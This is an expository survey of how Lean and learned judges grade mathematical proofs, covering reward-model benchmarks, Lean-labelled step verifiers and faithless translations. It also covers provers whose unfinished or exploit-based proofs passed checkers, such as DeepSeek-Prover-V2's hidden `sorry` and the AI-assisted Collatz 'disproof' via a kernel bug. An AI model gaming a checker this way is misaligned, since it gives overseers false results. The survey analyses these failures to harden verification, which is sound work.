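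The chance level differs between the tests. A model that guessed at random and independently each time would pass 25% of the pairwise comparisons, while one that always chose the first proof would pass none. In the pointwise test, random scores on a fine scale would pass 50% of the time. Coarser scales lower this rate because ties count as failures, and random yes-or-no scores would pass only 25% of the time. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that most models perform at or below the random baseline. In the pairwise test, this is true only if the baseline is 50%, which only Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded. Seventeen of the 26 models scored above 25%, some only barely.

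The order of the proofs had a large effect. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the valid proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%, so it chose the first proof almost regardless of content.

### How the Python pairs change the ranking

A model can reject a Python program just by detecting that it is not a Lean proof. The other pairs require some understanding of the argument or of Lean's rules. The table shows pairwise scores for the two kinds of pairs separately, for a selection of models.

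| Model | Trained mainly for | Overall | Python pairs | Average of the other four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | general use | 59.8% | 72% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general use | 45.7% | 56% | 39.5% |
| Selene-1-70B | judging | 44.4% | 96% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | general use | 39.7% | 38% | 37.0% |
| LMUnit-72B | judging | 36.8% | 94% | 22.5% |
| CompassJudger-14B | judging | 35.2% | 100% | 19.0% |
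| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | proving | 24.4% | 46% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | proving | 9.2% | 16% | 7.5% |

Ulusan and colleagues report that specialized judges clearly outperform provers, but most of this difference disappears when the Python pairs are excluded. On the remaining pairs, CompassJudger-14B and Gödel-Prover-V2-32B have the same average, and among the judges with published category scores, only Selene-1-70B stays well above 25%. CompassJudger-14B recognized every Python program but passed only 2% of the pairs with a long faulty proof. A developer who chose a judge by its overall score could therefore get one that recognizes programming languages but does poorly on long faulty proofs.

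Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did much worse than the specialized judges on the Python pairs. They may have given credit to code that solved the problem, even though the task was to prove a theorem in Lean.

Some of the overall scores do not match the scores by category. For Claude Opus 4.5, the categories average 65.6% pointwise and 56.0% pairwise, a few points below the overall scores. Dividing the same number of successes by 234 pairs instead of 250 would give both overall scores, perhaps because the researchers left out pairs without a usable response. The mismatch is much larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose pointwise score is 50.9% overall but averages 11.2% across the categories. The pointwise ranking of the weaker models is therefore unreliable.

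### Why good provers can be poor judges

The DeepSeek and Gödel provers write valid proofs for many of the problems in miniF2F, yet they came near the bottom of the pairwise ranking. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that these models learn from successful proofs and get little training in finding errors. They add that writing a valid sequence of tactics may take different skills from finding the faulty step in someone else's proof.

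Part of the gap may arise because provers often fail to give a usable verdict. Gödel-Prover-V2-8B chose the valid proof 10.8% of the time when it came first and 4.8% when it came second. A model that always picked a proof, but did so blindly, would average 50% across the two orders. The prover must therefore have strongly preferred the faulty proofs or, more likely, often failed to give a usable verdict. Training that concentrates on writing Lean code can weaken a model's ability to follow other instructions, and Ulusan and colleagues did not adapt their prompts to individual models. The results show that a prover is a poor judge without further training, but they are weaker evidence that provers cannot recognize a bad proof.

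This weakness does no harm in a system like JURY-RL, where a model from the same Gödel family writes the proofs and Lean checks them, so the prover never has to assess its own work. The pipeline needs a model's judgment only to compare the formal statement with the problem, and it uses a general reasoning model for that.

### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

Lean can classify valid and invalid proofs almost without error, but Ulusan and colleagues still want learned reward models because Lean's verdict contains so little information about a failed attempt. A proof that breaks down at its last step gets the same zero as nonsense. Lean benchmarks usually score models in the same all-or-nothing way. For example, the research group Epoch AI reports results on ProofBench, a set of graduate-level problems where a proof either passes Lean's check or earns nothing.

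The lack of partial credit matters most when training on hard problems. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight contains no valid proof about 92% of the time. Under GRPO, the policy then learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt was nearly complete. A reward model that could measure progress would let the policy learn from such problems before it could solve them.

A good reward model for this purpose would have to judge each step in context. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) notes that a true step can be useless for the current goal, while a short, unexplained tactic may be exactly what the proof needs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gets some of this information without a learned judge by turning Lean's feedback on each tactic into rewards.

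FormalRewardBench does not directly test whether a model can award partial credit. Each of its pairs contains a valid proof and an invalid response, which Lean can already tell apart. A useful reward model would have to rank two invalid proofs by how close they are to a valid one. A proof with a single wrong lemma name is nearly finished and deserves almost full marks, so a useful model with a coarse scale could reasonably give it the same score as the valid version. The pointwise test counts that as a failure.

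Developers could limit the risk by giving the highest reward only to proofs that Lean accepts and using the learned score to rank the rest. A failed proof, however persuasive, could then never receive a higher reward than a valid proof of the same theorem. But in a group where every attempt fails, GRPO would still turn small differences in the learned score into large advantages, as it does with JURY-RL's fallback. So on the hardest problems, the policy would learn almost entirely from the reward model's scores. Ulusan and colleagues do not settle whether a reward model that does better on their benchmark would produce a better prover.

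## Training a judge of written proofs on Lean's verdicts

When a proof fails, Lean also reports which line caused the error, so researchers can use it to grade single steps as well as whole proofs. This is fairly direct for a proof written in Lean. For a proof in ordinary language, someone first has to match each sentence to a piece of Lean code, and mistakes in the matching lead to wrong grades.

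### Rewards for single tactics

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, from June 2026, deals with the simpler case, in which the policy writes only Lean code. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If the proof fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the first faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.1. A later tactic gets no credit even if Lean reports no error in it, because the policy wrote it as the continuation of a broken proof.

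These scores supplement the usual GRPO advantage. Let gᵢ be 1 if attempt i passes and 0 otherwise, let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of these outcomes in the group, and let φ be a tactic's score. The first token of the tactic then receives

$$A=\frac{g_i-m}{\sigma}+(\varphi-m),$$

and the other tokens receive only the first term. The first token is usually the tactic's name, which largely determines what the step does. If one of eight attempts passes, the first token of a sound tactic in a failed attempt gets about −0.55 and that of a faulty one about −0.60. If all eight fail, the first term is zero and the values are −0.05 and −0.1. The policy can then still learn something from the problem, although the training discourages even the sound tactics a little.

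The gains were small. With 64 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter prover solved 56.7% of the miniF2F test problems before this training, about 57.9% after training on outcomes alone and 59.2% with both rewards. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, it stayed at about 19%. Dropping the first-error rule lowered the miniF2F result to 58.2% and the ProofNet result to 18.3%. Giving sound and faulty tactics the same penalty lowered the ProofNet result by about a point but made little difference on miniF2F, so the distinction between them explains little of the miniF2F gain.

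### Writing each step twice

*LeanPRM*, from October 2026, applies the first-error rule to ordinary prose. The researchers gave Claude models about 17,800 theorem statements from public Lean collections. For each theorem, a model wrote a numbered proof, with every step given both as a sentence and as the Lean code that carries it out. It wrote the proof in a single attempt and never saw Lean's response, because with feedback it would have repaired the genuine errors that the researchers wanted in the dataset.

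Lean then checked the code. If the code passed and a second model call found that the sentences matched it, every sentence was labeled correct. Otherwise, the sentences before the first failure were labeled correct and the rest incorrect.

Lean code can fail even when the mathematics is right. One proof in the collection shows that 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1 whenever d divides n. Its third step uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the code cites the library lemma in a form that this version of mathlib doesn't accept. The second model could patch a pure syntax error once. It sorted the other failures into six classes of mathematical error and four classes of problems with the formal code.

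To test the labels, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to judge flagged steps without seeing their classification. It judged that 103 of 120 steps in the four formal classes were sound, so the researchers discarded all proofs whose first failure was in one of these classes. This left 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with about 152,000 labeled steps.

Many doubtful labels probably remain. In each of the two largest mathematical classes, Claude Opus 5 also considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound, but the researchers kept both classes. They believe most of these steps were correct and failed for formal reasons. The "correct" labels were much more reliable, with only 1 of 52 proofs disputed. This difference is expected, because a rejection by Lean shows only that the particular code did not work.

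### The verifier's reward

The verifier being trained reads only the theorem and the numbered sentences. It writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives an overall verdict. Its reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,V,$$

where V is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a correct proof, R_step is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 if it rejects any. For a proof with an error, R_step is the share of correct steps that it accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. The table shows the result for a six-step proof in which steps 5 and 6 are incorrect.

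| Steps the verifier rejects | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.30 |
| None | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0.00 |

Multiplying the two shares stops the verifier from earning much by giving every step of a flawed proof the same label.

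### Comparison with human labels

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on this data and a second copy on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labeled dataset, with the same reward and number of updates. They tested both on LeanPRM-Bench, a set of 200 held-out proofs from the same pipeline, and on four outside benchmarks. The last column gives the range for four commercial models that received only a prompt: GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of Claude (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5).

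| Benchmark and measure | Untrained | PRM800K labels | Lean labels | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, every step labeled correctly | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% | 71.7–80.3% |
| Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% | 81.0–86.0% |
| IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% | 80.7–85.4% |
| PRMBench, first error found | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% | 47.1–48.6% |
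| ProcessBench, F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect proofs, so guessing scores 50%. The untrained model scored below 50% on Hard2Verify, probably in part because answers in the wrong format count as errors. The copy trained on PRM800K is a fairer comparison because it had also learned the format.

The verifier trained on Lean labels scored highest on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was ProcessBench, which contains short solutions like those in PRM800K. ProcessBench ignores a missing justification if the solution remains valid, while the Lean labels often count it as an error. The Lean-trained verifier was only slightly better than random choice at selecting correct proofs. When it picked one of 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, human graders had marked its choice correct 35.9% of the time, compared with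 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the PRM800K-trained copy.

The experiment also changed both the source of the labels and the kind of data, since the new data consists of proofs, while PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with final answers. The researchers did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from Lean.

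### The 26 proofs that four models mislabeled

All four commercial models mislabeled the same 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. A verifier trained for longer, on Lean-labeled data from several stages of the project, matched the benchmark's labels exactly on eight of them. At least one of those eight proofs has a doubtful label, and the result is impressive only if the labels are right.

That theorem states that any 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a fourth power. The proof sorts the numbers by whether the exponent of each of the nine possible primes is odd or even, which gives 512 types. The product of two numbers of the same type is a square. Step 5 claims that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs of the same type. Lean rejected the code for this step, and *LeanPRM* explains the label by saying that the written argument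 does not justify the count.

The written argument does justify it, however. If more than 512 numbers remain, two must have the same type. The proof sets this pair aside and applies the induction hypothesis to the other n − 2 numbers, which gives at least

$$1+\frac{(n-2)-512}{2}=\frac{n-512}{2}$$

pairs. The gap appears to be in step 6, which replaces the pairs with the set of square roots of their products and assumes that there are enough different roots. Two pairs can share a root: 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 are both 4². This is easy to repair, since the four numbers then have the product 4⁴, but the proof has to mention it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. The longer-trained verifier objected at step 5 and was marked right. The code for step 5 already counts roots, so Lean's objection may apply to the code and not to the sentence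 beside it.

In another of the eight, the proof stops before reaching its conclusion. Its last step only names a sum, and by convention the dataset marks the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect. The commercial models accepted all 19 steps. They should have noticed that the proof was unfinished, but the prompt did not tell them to record this as an error in the last step.

The longer-trained verifier also failed on 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial models labeled correctly. One contains a false algebraic identity, which Lean rejects by expanding both sides. The PRM800K-trained copy also caught the error, but the longer-trained verifier accepted the proof. It learned from Lean's labels but did not learn to check algebra as reliably as Lean does, and no kernel checks its verdicts on new proofs. It may have learned partly to recognize sentences that are hard to write in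 Lean, such as a long induction packed into one step.

### Translations that repair the mistake

In *LeanPRM*, one model writes the prose proof and the Lean code together. If the prose proof already exists, another model has to translate it into Lean, and the translation may correct the errors that the grader is supposed to find.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks students' proofs in a university linear algebra course. The tool translates each step into a Lean statement, tries to prove it, and reports the result in ordinary language. Students submitted 137 proofs in 23 study sessions. Experts found that the tool handled 1.7% of correct steps unfaithfully (18 of 1,038), compared with 18.8% of incorrect steps (22 of 117).

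In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean cannot process such a statement, so the translator kept revising its code until Lean accepted the statement's form. These revisions corrected the student's mistake, although the translator had instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the step was wrong.

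Only 40 of the 1,155 steps (3.5%) were translated unfaithfully, but 22 of those 40 were incorrect steps, compared with about four if the errors had been spread evenly. A developer who tested the translator only on correct proofs would measure 98% faithfulness and miss the problem. Errors on incorrect steps are the most harmful kind for a grader. A mistranslated correct step may lead to a false reject, which the student or policy can often get around by rewriting the step. When the translator repairs an incorrect step, the grader can falsely accept it on the basis of a valid Lean proof, and running a second kernel would not reveal the error. The repairs also follow a pattern, so a policy rewarded by such a grader could keep leaving out transposes because the translator would keep putting them back.

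In 11 rounds of revision, students noticed the repair and found their mistake because the verified statement differed from what they had written. In three other cases, they overlooked an unfaithful translation, usually because the tool had marked the step green. An automated training pipeline has no student to compare the verified statement with the original.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested for silent correction on a larger scale. A model altered each of 12,784 steps from correct solutions to make it invalid. Eight systems translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute the translations. Among the four specialized translators, Goedel, from the same family as JURY-RL's translator, was the least likely to turn a valid step into a false statement. It was also the most likely to turn an invalid step into a provable statement on the three harder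 of the four datasets. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 made invalid steps provable less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialized translators' training rewards provable statements, and so teaches them to repair steps as well as translate them.

Sometimes the repair makes a false step provable without correcting the error. One altered step assumed that 3^x = 5 and had 51 where the original had 45. The translator Kimina correctly made x a real number in the original but made it a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean could prove the false conclusion.

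### Filtering the formal evidence

*FaithSieve*, from August 2026, uses Lean during grading but tries to discard unfaithful translations first. A language model splits the proof into small inferences and selects the suspicious ones. For each of these, it writes a Lean statement and scores how well the statement preserves the original:

$$S=\sqrt{S_{\text{premises}}\cdot S_{\text{conclusion}}}\;\cdot S_{\text{overall}}.$$

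All scores run from 0 to 1. The overall score covers faults such as a reversed implication or a changed object. If the premises score 1, the conclusion scores 0.25 and the overall score is 0.8, then S = 0.4. The system tries to prove or refute the statement in Lean only if it passes this filter. If the search times out, the system treats the result as inconclusive, not as evidence against the step.

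With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the system gave the right verdict and located the first error, if there was one, in 81.4% of the olympiad proofs, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged them directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the system scored 84.5%, compared with 75.0% for direct judging. It used about 137 times as many tokens per problem as direct judging.

With Lean's evidence, the system wrongly rejected 14 of the 153 correct proofs in the olympiad set, down from 33, but accepted 8 of the 197 incorrect ones, the same number as before. It also located the first error more accurately in the proofs it rightly rejected. On the university set, it accepted 6 of 70 incorrect proofs, up from 4.

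Splitting the proof also helps without Lean. A version of the system that only organized the proof into small inferences scored 75.7% on the olympiad set. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) take splitting further in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They have a model rewrite the proof as separate modules in ordinary language, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then check the modules one at a time. On competition proofs, this method found about 90% of the faulty steps, the same as direct judging, but raised fewer false alarms. On research papers with known errors, it found more of the errors than direct judging did. The rewrite can also be unfaithful to the original proof, so the method includes an optional comparison of the two.

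Relaxing the filter in *FaithSieve* lowered its olympiad score to 70.9%, slightly below direct judging. Unfiltered Lean evidence can therefore be worse than none, although this test reused stored results and also changed other confidence thresholds. The filter is a model judge. Two experts reviewed 135 of its decisions and found that it had accepted 105 of 115 faithful statements, but also 13 of 20 unfaithful ones. Some of those 13 had an added assumption, some had a weaker conclusion, and some were trivially true. All three changes can make a statement easier to prove, so Lean is particularly likely to accept the statements that the filter should have rejected.

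## False proofs that Lean accepted

Most of the formal graders' mistakes described so far came from translation, and Lean checked the translated text correctly. In two other cases, Lean or the software around it wrongly accepted a proof. In 2025, software around Lean reported success for proofs that a DeepSeek model had left unfinished. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory.

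### A supposed new skill

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that write Lean proofs, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. DeepSeek trained both with GRPO, sampling 32 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the checking software reported a verified proof and 0 otherwise. The larger model proved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems stated in Lean.

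In what the paper calls an unexpected finding, the smaller model solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote Lean code without reasoning first. The larger model had failed on 13 of these, so the combined total rose from 49 to 62. The smaller model's proofs often used two library functions for cardinals (the sizes of finite and infinite sets), which the larger model's proofs did not use. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues suggested that this technique helped the smaller model with problems about the sizes of finite sets.

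The published scores already contained a warning sign. Reasoning first raised the same small model's miniF2F score from 75.0% to 82.0%, but the model solved only 11 PutnamBench problems that way. If all 13 extra proofs were invalid, its PutnamBench score without reasoning would drop to 10, close to the 11 it solved with reasoning. Because the paper printed only two examples of the technique, both invalid, readers could not check the rest.

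### How Lean users found the unfinished proofs

The day after the release, Wang Jingting raised the problem in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum. Both printed proofs relied on `apply?`, a command that searches the library for lemmas that might fit the current goal. The command is meant to be replaced with one of its suggestions before the proof is finished. If no suggestion finishes the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with a hidden `sorry`. The rest of each proof established almost nothing, and Jason Rute, another participant, noticed that one of them ignored most of the theorem's assumptions.

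Within hours, Marco Dos Santos ran the first proof through a different checker, which classified it as incomplete. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch AI, had also publicly questioned the PutnamBench proofs.

Thomas Zhu first suspected that the warning about `sorry` had been lost among the roughly 800 lines of suggestions that `apply?` printed for one proof. Zhu also thought the cardinals were a coincidence. Tests on Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, changed Zhu's mind. Lean normally gave a warning when `apply?` left a gap, but it gave none if the proof also left a certain detail of its types undetermined. The cardinal functions left that detail undetermined, so the supposed skill in using them had helped hide the gap.

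The users identified three bad proofs. One was for a miniF2F theorem that n nonnegative numbers with product 1 have a sum of at least n. The other two were the printed solutions to Putnam problems A4 from 2005 and B4 from 2007. The 2007 solution did not compile as printed, perhaps because the paper had lost the code's indentation.

The users' checks found only this one invalid proof among the 439 miniF2F solutions DeepSeek had published. It was in the validation half of the benchmark, so the 88.9% score on the test half did not change. The PutnamBench results were harder to assess because DeepSeek had not published the other proofs. Rute expected the larger model's total to stay close to 49, since that model did not use the cardinal functions. The small model's 13 extra solutions were much more doubtful. Zhu strongly suspected that all its cardinal proofs had the same fault, and *LeanTree*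 (2025) suggests that the fault may explain why the small model beat the large one on these problems.

DeepSeek's training method could have reinforced the fault. In GRPO, if Lean accepts only one of 32 attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of about +5.6, even if the proof is invalid. An earlier stage of training also used the miniF2F validation problems, and DeepSeek added every accepted proof from that stage to the training data. If the bad miniF2F proof came from that stage, the model later learned from it as a correct example.

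Even so, the models rarely used the trick on miniF2F. Rute asked why a model would not use `apply?` everywhere if that tactic could prove anything, and another participant suggested that DeepSeek had stopped training before the trick became common. DeepSeek's choice of training problems may also have kept it rare, because the model could already solve them some of the time, and a genuine proof earned the same reward as an unfinished one.

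### Why the kernel had not failed

Once the kernel has checked a proof, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the record of what it has established. In the DeepSeek cases, Lean's front end, which reads the text and runs the tactics, never sent the theorem to the kernel and reported no error or warning. The theorem therefore never entered the environment, and no later proof could have cited it.

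DeepSeek's software apparently treated the lack of an error message as success, without checking in Lean that the theorem existed. Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version of the prover, said in Jiang's discussion that the earlier checker relied on Lean's messages and that the new version probably used the same one.

In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) reviewed the checks that DeepSeek could have used. Building the file would not have exposed the fault, because the build finished without errors. Running `#print axioms` would have exposed it, because Lean would have returned an error that no such theorem existed instead of listing the theorem's axioms. Running lean4checker alone would have missed it, because that program rechecks stored theorems and Lean had not stored this one.

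Programs that compare a submission with a reference statement also caught the fault. Rob Lewis's autograder for student homework and a checker called SafeVerify both reported that the theorem was missing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) says that comparator does not address this fault. But comparator also looks for a proof of a trusted statement, so it should reject a submission without one.

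While investigating, Zhu found a separate fault in `#print axioms`. In Lean 4.19.0, the command could report that a theorem depended on no axioms even though its proof contained a `sorry`. Lean printed an error when it processed such a proof, so a developer who required both an error-free build and a clean list of axioms would still have rejected the proof.

A newer version of Lean would have helped DeepSeek too. Users reproduced the `apply?` fault only in versions up to 4.12.0, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise using 4.20.0 or later. But when one user checked DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions in version 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because theorems in the library had been renamed. A developer who upgrades Lean during a project may therefore reject valid proofs that the model learned to write for the old version.

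Another prover exploited a similar weakness in the Lean REPL, a program many projects use to send commands to Lean and read its output. One of the REPL's modes originally did not have the kernel check what each tactic added to the proof. *NanoProof* (2026) reports that this mode accepted 12 of its prover's incorrect proofs of miniF2F validation problems. The validation set has 244 problems, so these proofs could have raised a reported score by almost five percentage points. The REPL now checks the full proof after every tactic, and *NanoProof* also rechecks each finished proof directly in Lean.

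Other developers have also changed their tools. *LeanTree* bans `apply?` by default. *Seed-Prover* (2025) still allows it but checks final proofs through Lean's own interface. Unlike a ban on one known trick, a final check by the kernel also covers tricks that nobody has found yet.

### Added axioms and compiled code

Some worthless proofs pass without any bug in Lean. If a file contains an axiom that asserts the theorem, a prover can cite the axiom. A benchmark can create the same problem by accident, because its theorem statements usually have `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean adds the unproved statement to the environment, where a prover may be able to cite it.

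In their audit of five benchmarks, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 199 uses of an axiom or `sorry`, all of them in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover. They recommend stating open problems with the keyword `proof_wanted`, which makes Lean check that the statement is well formed without adding it to the environment. Such cases lack a check against a list of permitted axioms, normally the three in Lean's standard logic.

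The same list also excludes proofs that depend on compiled code. Some theorems reduce to a long calculation, which the kernel can do step by step, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the result without checking it. Lean records this assumption as an extra axiom, and a user who allows that axiom relies on the whole compiler as well as the kernel. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`, a proposition that should be unprovable and that implies every other statement. Comparator therefore rejects proofs that use `native_decide`, even when the calculation is correct.

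The compiled code that runs Lean can also have faults. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a very short, meaningless proof of the theorem with the usual blue ticks beside it. The security company had found a fault in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of strings, not in the kernel's rules, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The ticks alone did not distinguish this proof from the theorem's genuine formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists among the major formalized results.

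### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1, so a disproof would have to show that some number never does.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the events of July 2026 in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026):

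- **July 25:** Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`.
- **July 28:** Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix an hour later and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2.
- **August 1:** De Moura published the postmortem.

The bug concerned inductive types, which Lean users define by listing the ways to build their elements. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees.

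To process a nested type, Lean's kernel replaces the inner part with an auxiliary type. For example, if a tree type is defined using lists of trees, the kernel replaces those lists with a special list type that holds only these trees. Parameters that weren't used to build a type's elements disappeared during this replacement, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could put an invalid expression in such a parameter and use it to prove `False`, and from that the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

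A user could not have triggered the bug by accident, because Lean's front end does check these parameters. The proof had to use a metaprogram, a program that works on Lean's own definitions and proofs, to send the faulty definition directly to the kernel. De Moura calls the bug an implementation error, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Lean's logic forbids the definition, but the kernel failed to enforce the rule.

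### Why comparator and nanoda accepted it

Comparator replays the finished proof separately, which stops code that tampers with Lean during the build. In the Collatz case, however, the faulty definition was part of the proof itself, so comparator would have replayed it too, and the official kernel would have skipped the same check again. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug worked even with comparator.

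A bug from the previous week also let a malicious program get a proof of `False` past the kernel, but it was less serious because the program had to run in the same process as the kernel. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on July 22. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a program running in that process already had simpler ways to cheat, and comparator was not affected.

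A second kernel should have stopped the Collatz proof. The main alternative to the official kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda checked the parameters that the official kernel skipped, but until mid-July it lacked a check on expressions that extract one component from a structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this unrelated bug, and a fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report. The Collatz proof passed the older version of nanoda because that version wrongly accepted the expression that the proof hid from the official kernel.

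It is unclear how the proof came to exploit both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them. In either case, the proof still needed to be checked with an up-to-date version of nanoda.

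A third kernel, lean4lean, would not have helped because its code for inductive types was translated from the official kernel's and had the same bug. The lean4lean-based effort to verify the kernel does not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura expects that covering them would have exposed the bug.

### The debate over kernel design

Lean stores a complete record of each proof, so anyone can write another program to check it. This is known as the de Bruijn criterion. De Moura defended independent checking in a March 2026 post, *Who Watches the Provers?*

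Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, considers these stored proofs unnecessary. Isabelle follows the LCF architecture, named after an earlier proof assistant by Robin Milner. In this design, theorems are a type of data that the programming language allows only the kernel's functions to create. The system can therefore discard the proof once the kernel has accepted each step.

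Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, uses the Collatz case to criticize Lean's approach. He knows of no independent checker that has caught a soundness error the original kernel missed, and nanoda accepted this false proof too. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere but that breaks down when the first car does. He also argues that systems with stored proofs tend to put too much into the kernel. As ammkrn explains in *What is the kernel?*, Lean's kernel must check the definition of every inductive type and generate the rules for reasoning about it.

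The criticism of kernel size fits the July bug well. In Isabelle's main logic, code outside the kernel builds inductive types from simpler principles, and the kernel checks each step of the construction. A mistake in that outside code would normally make the construction fail rather than produce a false theorem. But a small kernel can still have bugs, and Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle.

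His objection to stored proofs is weaker when the proof comes from an untrusted model. Comparator needs a stored proof so that it can run the final check in a separate process from the model's code. This separation was enough to stop the bug Hulin found. Without a stored proof, a developer would have to run the model's code again and rely on the proof assistant to contain it.

In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) imagines a contractor who conceals gaps in the verification of an operating system, perhaps by changing how formulas appear on the screen. He wrote that designing proof assistants against this kind of attacker "smacks of paranoia". Reinforcement learning has since made the threat more realistic, because training rewards a prover for whatever the checker accepts, even if the prover has no intent to deceive.

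De Moura argues that independent kernels still work, since the Collatz proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. This is a fair defense, because an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof. Two separately written kernels are unlikely to accept the same accidental error, but they offer less protection against a model that can read both programs and search for a proof that passes both. A second kernel also adds little protection if it contains code copied from the first.

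Paulson's observation that no independent checker has caught such an error is also limited evidence against such checkers, because soundness bugs are rare and, until recently, few people submitted proofs designed to exploit them. The July case is not a counterexample to his observation, since a person, not a second kernel, identified the bug.

### Defenses in use since July

The developers have since made the kernel stricter about inductive types. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the August release rejects further irregular definitions that could previously have appeared in places the kernel did not check. The organization that develops Lean has also promised more testing and more independent kernels.

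The Lean Kernel Arena's shared tests now cover this area too. Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, the results page for one kernel, includes several small tests of nested types. Some tests have a required verdict, so a kernel fails if it accepts a forbidden definition or rejects a valid one. The page shows no required verdict for the others. A shared test suite helps developers check whether other kernels share a bug found in one, but it cannot reveal a bug that nobody has thought to test for.

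The table compares how the main checks would have handled the two cases. Several entries are inferences from how the faults worked rather than results of reported tests.

| Check | DeepSeek's unfinished proofs | Collatz "disproof" |
|---|---|---|
| Building the file without errors | Accepts | Accepts |
| Listing the axioms | Rejects: no such theorem | Accepts |
| lean4checker alone | Finds nothing to check | Accepts |
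| Comparison with a trusted statement, using the official kernel of the time | Rejects: theorem missing | Accepts |
| The same comparison, with the older nanoda added | Rejects: theorem missing | Accepts |
| The same comparison, with the updated nanoda added | Rejects: theorem missing | Rejects |

A developer therefore needs both a trusted statement and at least one up-to-date, independently written kernel. According to Lean's release notes, some of the kernel bugs fixed this summer also affect comparator unless the user adds an external checker such as nanoda.

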